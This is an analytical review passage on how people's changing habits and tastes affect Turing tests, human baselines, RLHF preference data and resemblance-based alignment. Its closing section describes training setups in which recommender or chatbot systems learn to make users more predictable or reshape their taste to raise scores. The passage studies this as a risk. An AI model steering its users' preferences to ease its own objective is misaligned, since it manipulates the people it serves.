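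In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with hidden partners and decides who is human. The strongest recent evidence comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers, who each played four rounds as the judge and four as the hidden person. The judge chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. In a second experiment with 205 other Prolific workers, every conversation lasted 15 minutes.

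Some of the models had a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The others had only a basic instruction to convince the judge, along with some background information. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that judges were paying attention. Whenever a judge chose the machine, they were also rejecting a real person:

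| AI system | Time limit | Games | Judge took the real person for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 254 | 185 (73%) |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 247 | 139 (56%) |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 123 | 47 (38%) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 141 | 50 (35%) |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 133 | 31 (23%) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 125 | 27 (22%) |
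| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 89 (59%) |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 151 | 84 (56%) |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 95 | 16 (17%) |

Judges rejected the real person in 479 of the 1,023 five-minute games (47%), but the rate depended heavily on the opponent. People drawn from the same groups lost 73% of games against GPT-4.5 with the persona and 35% without it, so the overall rate doesn't measure how machine-like people are. The model with the persona may have fitted the judges' idea of a person better. Jones and Bergen suggest that the real people might have done as well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

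A Finnish test gave similar results with a different kind of prompt. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) asked ChatGPT to write its own instructions for passing as human. In May 2026, 36 judges compared ChatGPT 5.2 with a real person, both answering in Finnish. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 took the person for the machine and 3 were undecided. The researchers had expected the judges to do better than chance and counted the model as passing if they didn't. With only 36 games, though, the judges could be considerably better than chance without the test detecting it. The researchers also told the model how long the human answer was, which removed length as a possible clue.

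A judge who knows the person being imitated has a more definite standard for comparison than a general idea of humans. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of themselves from ten years of messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, they chose between the system and a friend imitating the author, and picked the system seven times. Neither result is distinguishable from guessing. The messages also span ChatGPT's release, so if the author's style changed in that time, the system may be imitating a mixture of the old style and the new.

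People also mistake human speech for AI. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges correctly identified about 70% of the dialogues between two people and 84% of those between a person and a machine. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners heard clips of scam calls. For five of the recordings of real people, 45% to 68% of listeners thought the voice was AI. These recordings were often emotionally restrained. Listeners also often took expressive AI voices for human.

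Judges in Turing tests were mistaking people for machines long before today's chatbots. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) notes that researchers had named this the "confederate effect" by 2005. The paper argues that judges are really looking for normal behaviour, so an unusual person can fail. If judges' idea of normal changes, a person can therefore start failing more often without writing any differently.

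### Whether judges' expectations have changed

The rates at which judges mistake real people for machines can't be compared over time if the tests had different formats. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), by Jones and Bergen, judges took 34% of real people for machines, compared with 73% in the GPT-4.5 games. But the earlier test had two parties, so the judge talked to one partner in each game and could decide that every partner was human. The GPT-4.5 games had three parties, so the judge had to reject either the person or the machine, and a convincing machine made the person more likely to be rejected.

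A fairer comparison is with *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), which also used a two-party test. Its judges took 33% of people for machines, almost the same as before. Judges in both studies took ELIZA for a person 22% of the time. Because ELIZA works by fixed rules, a large change in its result would suggest that the judges had changed. There's no sign of that between these two studies, though they were only about a year apart and may have had different kinds of participants.

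Another two-party test from 2023, the online game *Human or Not?*, had more than 1.5 million players. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they correctly identified 68% of their partners overall but only 60% of the bots, so they must have mistaken fewer than 32% of the real people for bots. Di Maio and colleagues have built a group version of the test that people can join repeatedly, which could show how the same judges change over time. So far they have reported one trial, with 17 people and 19 models.

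There is better evidence that judges have definite expectations of AI and that some are out of date. In the Finnish test, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 assessments, of which two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In earlier versions of this game, in which people imitated members of other social groups, language had been the most reliable clue. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges took ELIZA for a human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

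Readers may also have a new way to criticise human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books, collected in February and March 2026. Only 4.4% suggested that AI had written the book, but such reviews appeared in every category and made up 5.7% of those for gardening books. Some reviewers gave concrete evidence, while others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about formulaic writing. A judge who uses the label this way may well apply it to dull human writing. But Dibia collected the reviews only once, so they don't show a trend.

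Using chatbots more doesn't seem to make people better judges. Jones and Bergen's 2023 study found that judges who knew more about language models were more accurate, but in the three-party experiments, neither such knowledge nor frequent chatbot use had a consistent effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that exposure to chatbots is changing how people judge.

Jones and Bergen point out that results could change quickly as people revise their expectations of machines and of each other. The model, the real people and the judges in a Turing test can therefore all change. Researchers could measure changes in the judges by showing saved conversations from an old test to new judges. If the new judges resembled the original ones in other ways but rejected more of the same real people, only their expectations could explain the difference. The new judges couldn't ask their own questions,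 but the original judges' questions would be the same for everyone. None of these tests did this, or checked whether the real people wrote differently from people before ChatGPT. The tests therefore show that models can pass for human, but not whether changes in people have made it easier.

### Developers who no longer want to work without AI

People's skills and working habits can change as well as their style. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in February that this had undermined its own experiment on software developers. In the original study, METR had experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. From August 2025 it repeated the experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. A negative number in this table means that developers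 finished faster with AI:

| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

These estimates seem to show that AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up, although both later intervals include zero. METR thinks developers probably benefited more from AI by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made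 refusals more common, though it believes the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI.

The missing developers and tasks are probably the ones for which AI helps most, so the estimates are likely to understate the speedup. Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of the time on six tasks and 50% on four others, an average of 26%. If the developer withholds two of the four, the average falls to 20%, and if the developer withholds all four, it falls to 10%. Random assignment can't fix this because it happens only after developers have chosen which tasks to submit.

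During the work, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI would look too short, which would also understate the speedup. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, and that error could go in either direction.

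A speedup can also grow either because the tools improve or because developers become slower without them. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That describes reluctance, not a loss of skill, and the experiment can't show whether developers had become slower. The ten returning developers worked without AI in both studies, but on different tasks.

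Researchers who collect writing done without AI could have the same problem. The people most willing to write unaided may be those who use chatbots least, and their style may have changed least. A supervised sample would then underestimate how much people's writing has changed. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't withhold. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part.

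### What reporting standards leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, has the most detailed requirements for human baselines. It is a reporting standard for tests of whether models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. At a minimum, a report must give the number of participants, their qualifications, their results, and the time and resources they were allowed. For full credit, it must also describe how the evaluators recruited and motivated them, how long they typically spent on a question and how uncertain the results are. It must disclose any important differences between the human test and the AI test.

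These rules would usually reveal whether participants could use AI during the test, since AI is a resource. The sample report that McCaslin and colleagues provide allows internet access but excludes AI tools. However, the standard has no item for when the evaluators collected the baseline or how often participants normally use AI. For the model, by contrast, a report must identify the exact version, and the sample text gives a time stamp down to the second. McCaslin and colleagues describe human performance as "a more static comparison point" than the results of the latest models. That's surely true, but a baseline from 2021 could still differ from one collected in 2026.

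*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education under the same conditions as the AI, with the same instructions and external tools. This would make the comparison fairer, but those given the same tools may not have the same experience with them. A representative sample in 2026 will also include many regular chatbot users, so it will differ from one drawn under the same rules in 2021.

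*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) pays more attention to change. It warns that control-group participants may secretly use AI, and cites interviews in which researchers described "shifting user baselines" as a problem. It also notes that many thresholds for dangerous capabilities don't specify whether the human they refer to has AI help. This matters because a model could match an unaided expert but fall well short of one who uses an earlier model.

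Many evaluators don't follow even the existing standards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from three developers against STREAM and found that the reports included many details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found important omissions in how language researchers describe human evaluations, even though it gave credit for any information at all. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 635 benchmarks and found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Their framework has a category for pilot studies and baselines, but asking for a baseline doesn't ensure that evaluators record its date.

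A paper could report the test date and participants' AI use in a sentence or two, such as "Forty biologists took the test in March 2026 without AI. Thirty-one of them use a chatbot at work at least once a week."

### Benchmarks with checkable answers

Changes in human writing matter much less when a benchmark has answers that anyone can check, such as proofs or programs that must pass tests. A model's score on these doesn't depend on how people write. The changes are most likely to affect benchmarks that score a model by its similarity to human writing or behaviour, and those in which people judge how human it seems.

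Even when answers can be checked, a claim that a model has reached human level depends on the people it is compared with. Suppose people get 60% of questions right alone and 90% with a chatbot. If 30% of the participants secretly use one, the human baseline will be 69%. A model that scores 66% will seem worse than people, although it did better than those who worked alone. The model's own score and comparisons between models on the same questions are still correct.

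## Collecting preferences from raters who use and read AI

When a rater picks the better of two chatbot answers, there is usually nothing to check the choice against, so a change in how raters choose also changes the training data. AI can affect the choice in several ways. A rater may paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its verdict, or have it write the reasons. Another may choose alone, but with a taste formed by reading a lot of chatbot prose. A third may have no view of their own and pick whichever answer looks longer, tidier or more expert, as chatbot answers often do.

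Model judges have well-documented biases, but apparently nobody has published an estimate of how many preference labels come from raters who consult a model. Experiments clearly show that raters' judgements can be unstable and depend on surface cues. The claim that reading AI text changes which answers people prefer is so far only an inference.

### How a taste for AI style reaches the chatbot

The formula for preference data given earlier, known as the Bradley-Terry model, uses a single score for each answer. To see what a change of taste does, we can split the difference between two scores into quality and style:

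log-odds of preferring answer A = quality difference + w × style difference

The log-odds that raters prefer answer A to answer B are 0 when the raters split evenly. The style weight w is how much raters favor an answer for sounding like a chatbot. Suppose A sounds more like a chatbot by one unit and is worse by 0.4. If w is 0.2, the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, and A wins 45% of the time. If w is 0.6, they are −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2, and A wins 55% of the time, although it is still the worse answer.

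A reward model trained on many such votes will score A 0.2 below its rival in the first case and 0.2 above it in the second. If the chatbot initially gave both answers equally often, and the penalty β for changing its behaviour is 0.1, ideal training on these scores would make it give A 12% of the time with the first set of votes and 88% with the second. A shift of 10 percentage points in the votes would therefore change how often the chatbot gives A by 76 points. A stronger penalty would reduce this effect, and real training never reaches the ideal.

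A shift in only some of the raters can still have a large effect on the chatbot. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the algebra for a shift that affects a fraction of the labels. If 30% of raters move from a weight of 0.2 to 0.6, A's share of the votes rises only from 45% to 48%, but with β at 0.1 the chatbot's odds of giving A more than triple. Hiring more raters of the same kind doesn't help, because their errors are all in the same direction.

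Raters who are tired of the style would have the opposite effect. With a weight w of −0.2, A wins 35% of the time, compared with 40% on quality alone. Strong dislike can also make raters reject the better answer. If A were better by 0.4 and w were −0.6, A would still lose 55% of the time, and training would steer the chatbot away from it.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a real example of this amplification in *PRISM-X*. They trained versions of a Llama model on PRISM, a collection of ratings that 1,500 people gave to chatbot answers in 2023, and in 2025 brought back 530 of those people to compare the results. The trained versions flattered users more than the original model did, behaved more like a friend, and wrote longer answers (355 characters on average, against 306). The answers got longer even though the models in the 2023 study had been instructed to stay under 50 words so that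 length would matter less.

In the 2025 comparison, each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen (a log-odds weight of about 0.45). The version trained on everyone's pooled ratings had 1.31 times the original's odds of being chosen. Its answers were 49 characters longer, which at that rate would account for most of the advantage. Longer answers may also have contained more useful information, so raters may not have preferred them for style alone.

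### Raters who let a model choose

Many crowdworkers have used AI for paid writing tasks, so some raters probably use it to compare answers. Choosing between two answers is less work than writing a summary, which makes using AI less tempting, but reading two long technical answers carefully is still tedious.

We know more about how a chatbot's choices would affect the data. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) summarises research finding that model judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own writing. They may favour their own writing because they find it easy to predict. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models chose the more flattering of two answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Raters who let such a model choose for them would add a preference for flattery that the people didn't show.

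A developer who looks only at averages could easily miss the substitution. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to rank the conversations that participant had ranked. GPT-4o's overall results for the four models correlated almost perfectly with the human ones (0.99), although four models are very few for a correlation and GPT-4o swapped the top two. For individual conversations, it picked the participant's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own numerical ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time.

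Some raters may choose for themselves and have a chatbot explain the choice. Rating projects can unintentionally encourage this. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their participants that they couldn't accept submissions without sufficiently detailed and careful justifications. People are often willing to adopt a model's account of their views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI-written version until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph. So a rater's approval of a written reason doesn't show that the reason came from the rater. However, the study concerned opinions and didn't test whether a model's explanation would change which answer someone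 chose.

### Preferences formed on the spot

Even a conscientious rater may not have a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the responses used in RLHF aren't genuine preferences. They searched PRISM and found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those 136, the prompt and the answer were exactly the same. One participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

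Some of these differences may be reasonable. PRISM participants saw up to four answers at once and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing a number, so a greeting could look better or worse depending on the answers beside it.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. In 29% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points, and in 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

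Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency leans toward leniency rather than being random noise. But this may be because a person who rates almost every dangerous prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters would look more reliable whether or not their judgement was better. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. The 18.6% still shows that a developer's choice of which raters to keep can change what counts as the human verdict.

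Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when their choice is swapped for the option they rejected. Psychologists call failing to notice such a swap "choice blindness". Each of 50 people on Prolific compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers. After half of the choices, they saw the answer they had supposedly selected and were asked to explain why it was better. Four of these times, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants pointed this out in 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never did. Some praised details of the answer they had turned down.

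The result suggests that many of the preferences were weak, but a person can choose sensibly and then forget the details or trust what the page shows. Ordinary rating projects also don't swap anyone's choices. The experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on raters' explanations than against relying on their choices. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is a more worrying result for the choices.

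Wu also trained reward models after randomly swapping some of the labels in that dataset. With 30% swapped, a small reward model still agreed with more than 61% of the original labels in a test, but the correlation between its scores and the length of the answers rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Unreliable labels can therefore make a reward model depend more on a surface cue even if raters' taste for it hasn't changed. Errors in close comparisons had the largest effect. Swapping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences reversed 40% of the reward model's choices, while swapping the 30% with the largest differences reversed 23%. A slight preference for a style can also decide the vote in close comparisons.

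Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) used pairs of answers to isolate five cues: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A model had rewritten both answers in each pair, so rewriting alone couldn't explain a preference. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per cue. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. They disagreed more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, but about 15% of the time for lists.

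Some of that disagreement comes from noise in the human majority vote. When people are evenly divided, the majority of three votes is close to a coin toss, and even a perfect reward model would often disagree with it. People were roughly evenly divided about flattery. The average disagreement fell to 32.5% when the reward models were also trained on extra examples in which the answer with the added feature loses. The drop came mainly from jargon and vagueness, while disagreement about lists and flattery rose slightly.

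None of these three studies compared people who had read a lot of chatbot prose with people who hadn't, so they don't directly test the effect of exposure to AI.

### Leading raters towards a particular rule

If people form preferences while answering, the way a developer asks should influence what they choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned to drive a vehicle across a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining points for coins and for reaching a goal. They then compared pairs of short routes. They could judge a route by the points it collected or by how good its decisions were, and these two rules sometimes favoured different routes.

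The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other without changing the game's scoring. Some participants saw a number for each route, calculated with one of the rules, but weren't told to use it. Others were trained to apply a rule. Both methods shifted choices significantly towards the rule the researchers had picked. A third method changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or good decision-making. Its effect was smaller and significant only for the question about immediate outcomes.

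The groups were small (about 40 people each for the displayed numbers, ten for the training and nine for the questions), and routes on a grid are much simpler than text. Closer agreement with a rule also didn't always improve the results. Training people to count points made their choices more predictable, but the reward function learned from them performed comparatively poorly. Still, if an unexplained number on the screen can change people's choices, a chatbot's verdict in another window might too. Developers could also train raters to pay less attention to style, though this experiment didn't test that.

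### Raters whose taste has changed

The case for a change in taste starts from the idea that raters like familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that raters in existing preference data tended to favour the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. They called this typicality bias. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* says raters "almost always" favoured the more probable answer in the 6,874 pairs examined, but the paper describes only a systematic tendency. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias.

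If people like what is familiar, and chatbot prose is becoming familiar, they should come to like it more. The part of this argument about chatbots lacks direct evidence. A base model learns largely from text that people have published, so the text it assigns high probability is conventional writing in general, and people could have preferred such writing long before chatbots.

The closest experimental evidence is the synonym game described earlier, in which playing with a chatbot made people prefer its words for everyday things. The experiment doesn't show whether months of reading chatbot answers would make someone prefer a whole answer for its style.

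PRISM-X comes closest to following raters over time. Between November 2023 and September 2025, the share of its 530 participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Personalised guidance was the only kind of request that became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

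This is weak evidence that taste stayed the same. People readily agree with a view presented as their own, as Wu's experiment showed. The participants' taste in prose could also have changed while their general wishes stayed the same. For example, someone may have wanted clear answers in both years but may now find a different style clear. Such a change would not have shown up, because the participants didn't rate their 2023 answers again. Kirk and colleagues are releasing the choices together with the records of AI use, so others could check whether people whose use rose the most now give more weight to length or flattery.

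Comparisons between heavy and light users are no more informative. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), frequent and occasional users gave the style of AI writing almost identical average scores (2.89 and 2.86), but they were rating AI writing in general rather than choosing between texts. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) also compared experienced and infrequent users, but asked which emails they wanted help with. As its title suggests, what people say they prefer can be a poor guide to what they choose.

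Exposure to AI changes some preferences unrelated to wording. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked a chatbot for advice on five consecutive days. It attributes several changes in how they interacted with the chatbot mainly to repeated exposure, whether or not the chatbot was personalised.

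There is also evidence that people tire of a style. The month-long study in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that tried to build a relationship with ones that avoided it. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 percentage points more engaging, but the appeal declined over the month. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would overestimate how much people would like the style later. The raters who disliked "delve" in Juzek and Ward's first study may also have tired of the word.

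So exposure might raise the style weight for some features and lower it for others. An average across all AI features could then show no change even though raters' tastes had shifted.

### Rating the same answers every year

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have proposed an audit for a different cause of change in raters. They hypothesize, without direct evidence, that people who work for long periods under distressing conditions come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance. Their audit would check whether ratings drift during a work session or over months, whether the drift remains after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, and whether raters with the same working conditions change together.

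They also propose testing public models with 200 prompts and measuring how quickly and strongly the answers reassure the user. This could reveal a pattern in the answers, but not whether the raters caused it, because the developer may have wanted a warm chatbot. Researchers need the raters' own records to find the cause, and also to tell whether the raters' exposure to AI had an effect.

A developer or research group could collect such records by saving a set of answer pairs and having people rate them every year. The text, the question and the screen layout should stay the same. The set needs pairs that match in style but differ in quality, for example because one answer contains an error, as well as pairs with the same content in two styles. The earlier example shows why both are necessary. These are the shares of votes that the first answer would get:

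| First answer compared with the second | w = 0.2 | w = 0.6 | w = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same style, worse by 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Same quality, more model-like | 55% | 65% | 45% |
| Worse by 0.4 and more model-like | 45% | 55% | 35% |

The last row alone can't show why the votes changed, because raters might care more about style or less about the error. If only taste has changed, the first row stays at 40%, but if more raters are choosing at random, every result moves towards 50%. With a weight of 0.6 and a third of the raters choosing at random, the first two rows would be about 43% and 60%.

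Raters should see a few pairs twice, some time apart, with the answers swapped the second time. This measures their consistency and any preference for one side of the screen. As with written samples, researchers should report the results with and without any raters they exclude.

Some of the rating should be supervised so that raters can't consult a chatbot. If online raters increasingly prefer model-like answers but supervised raters don't, some of the online raters may be using chatbots to choose. All raters should report whether they used AI for the task and how often they use it or read its output in daily life. The sample should include people who rarely use chatbots, though they will become harder to find.

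Following the same people would show whether those whose AI use rose also changed their taste. They may remember the pairs, so each year's sample should include some new raters. People who start using chatbots heavily may also differ from others in their work, age or interests, and those differences could explain a change in taste. To test whether chatbot style itself causes the change, an experiment could randomly assign people to a month of answers in either a typical chatbot style or a plainer one, and have them rate the fixed set before and after. A quicker start would be to have PRISM's participants rate their saved 2023 answers again.

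The sample size needed depends on the smallest change researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 65%, they need about 370 independent votes in each year. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52.4%, the share that Juzek and Ward found for word-heavy abstracts, would take about 6,800 votes in each year. Votes from the same person or workplace provide less information than independent votes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation (0.1) within each group, could provide as little information as 48 independent raters.

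If the style weight has changed, the developer has to decide whether to correct for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, raters stand in for the designers, who can overrule a taste they don't share. In the second, raters provide evidence. If the question is whether an answer is accurate, a growing taste for its style is an error that the developer should remove from the scores, but if the question is what the public likes, the new taste counts. In the third, raters have authority to decide on the public's behalf, and their new taste counts here too. In both cases where it counts, the raters must represent the public and have made the choices themselves.

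## Defining alignment as resemblance to human behaviour

Aligning an AI system usually means getting it to act on what people want or value. Values are hard to measure and behaviour is much easier, so developers often use a resemblance target, which counts a model as better the closer it comes to what people do. The developer looks for the model that minimises:

D(model's behaviour, human behaviour at time t)

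D can be any measure of distance, from the difference in how often a word appears to the MMD between two collections of text.

Pretraining is the plainest example. Its usual measure of error, cross-entropy, has two parts:

cross-entropy = unpredictability of human text + distance between model and human text

When the collection of human text is fixed, training can't change the first part of the error, so it can reduce the total only by making the model more like the people who wrote the collection. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate sample answers in the same way. Coyne notes that a model that has only been pretrained tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased ones, which is why developers train it further.

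Preference training can also aim for resemblance to human behaviour. Coyne argues that when raters serve as a poll of community opinion, it makes more sense for the reward model to learn what percentage of people find an answer offensive than to learn only the majority's verdict. A developer could also train a model to match the public's survey answers or moral judgments by minimising the difference between the model's percentages and the public's. For writing assistants, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) proposes aiming for the text that the person would have produced with enough time and effort.

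If a model has no effect on people, a developer can reduce the distance between model and human behaviour only by changing the model. Once people pick up habits from earlier versions of the model, the distance can also shrink because people have changed.

### A two-line model

Suppose one number describes how strongly a text shows some habit. People start at 0 and the model at 10. In each round, people move 10% of the way to the model, and the developer retrains the model so that it moves 50% of the way to people:

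people's new position = people + 0.1 × (model − people)

model's new position = model + 0.5 × (people − model)

The table compares this with a developer who moves the model only 10% of the way each round:

| Round | People (model moves 50%) | Model | Gap | People (model moves 10%) | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 8.00 |
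| 2 | 1.40 | 3.00 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 8.20 | 6.40 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 3.36 | 6.64 | 3.28 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 4.46 | 5.54 | 1.07 |
| Eventually | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

The gap shrinks to zero in both cases. People close a share of it equal to their own rate divided by the sum of the two rates. They move one sixth of the 10 points when their rate is 10% and the other is 50%, and half when both are 10%. If the developer never changed the model, people would eventually close the whole gap and settle at 10.

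Judged by the resemblance target, all three outcomes are complete successes. The final gap contains no information about who moved.

Undisclosed AI text in the retraining data makes people move further toward the model. Suppose the model wrote 40% of the "human" text used for retraining. The developer intends to move the model halfway to people, but moves it halfway to the mixture, which is only 30% of the way to people. People and the model then both settle at 2.5 instead of 1.67.

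The two-line model has a single habit and a single average person, so it can't show people becoming more alike. Its rates are invented and constant, but people may adopt a word and later avoid it, as seems to have happened with "delve". It also assumes that people have no attachment to their old habits and that developers want only resemblance.

Those last two assumptions matter most. If something else, such as the older books people read, also drew them slightly back towards 0 each round, both sides would eventually settle at 0. If other training kept drawing the model slightly back towards 10, perhaps because a reward favoured that style, both would settle at 10. The exact resting points of 1.67 and 5 therefore aren't predictions, but a gap of zero is still compatible with very different outcomes for people.

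### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem more generally. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that result from using it. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk, and performatively stable if retraining on those data would produce the same model again.

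Their example of the difference is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the predicted chance exceeds 50%. If a model starts by predicting 50%, the chance of heads is 70%. After retraining, the model predicts 70%, and the chance rises to 74%. After another round, it predicts 74%, and the chance rises to 74.8%. The prediction settles at 75%, where it equals the actual chance of heads.

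However, predicting 83% lowers the average squared error further, from 0.188 to 0.183. The true chance of heads is then about 77%, so the prediction is off by nearly seven points, but the error is lower because the prediction makes the coin less random and therefore easier to predict.

The same thing could happen with language. If people learn to write from models, the unpredictability of human text, a term in the formula for cross-entropy, is no longer fixed. A model's error can then fall because people's writing has become more uniform, even if the model hasn't become better at imitating them.

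Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. They also give conditions under which stable and optimal models are close. However, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that in general a stable model can be far from optimal.

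The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whenever someone deploys it. But people keep habits they picked up from earlier models, so slow retraining has a different effect. In the coin example, a developer who retrains cautiously still ends up at 75%, whereas in the two-line model, cautious retraining means that people make more of the adjustment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a method that deliberately slows retraining to prevent large jumps. That may be sensible for a bank, but a chatbot developer who wants to leave people's habits alone would have a reason to retrain faster.

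### When changing people pays

In the two-line model, people's movement is a side effect, but a training process can also select for it without anyone intending this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by predicting more accurately, by making its users more predictable, or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

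Whether a system exploits the second possibility depends on how developers train it. In simple tests, Krueger and colleagues found that systems given ordinary training almost never did. They then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations trained this way often learned to give up accuracy now to get an easier task later, although the measure of success was the same.

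In a simulated news service, the outer loop improved accuracy but also made users' interests change faster and further. Recommendations changed users by design in this simulation, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in real life. The proposed fix was to rotate learners between environments so that none benefited from changes it had made itself. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

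A chatbot trained once on a fixed collection of text can't benefit from changing its readers. But if a company gave several versions to separate groups of users for months, then kept the one whose style got the highest ratings from its own group, the company would be running something like the outer loop. It could end up choosing the version that had done most to shape its users' taste.

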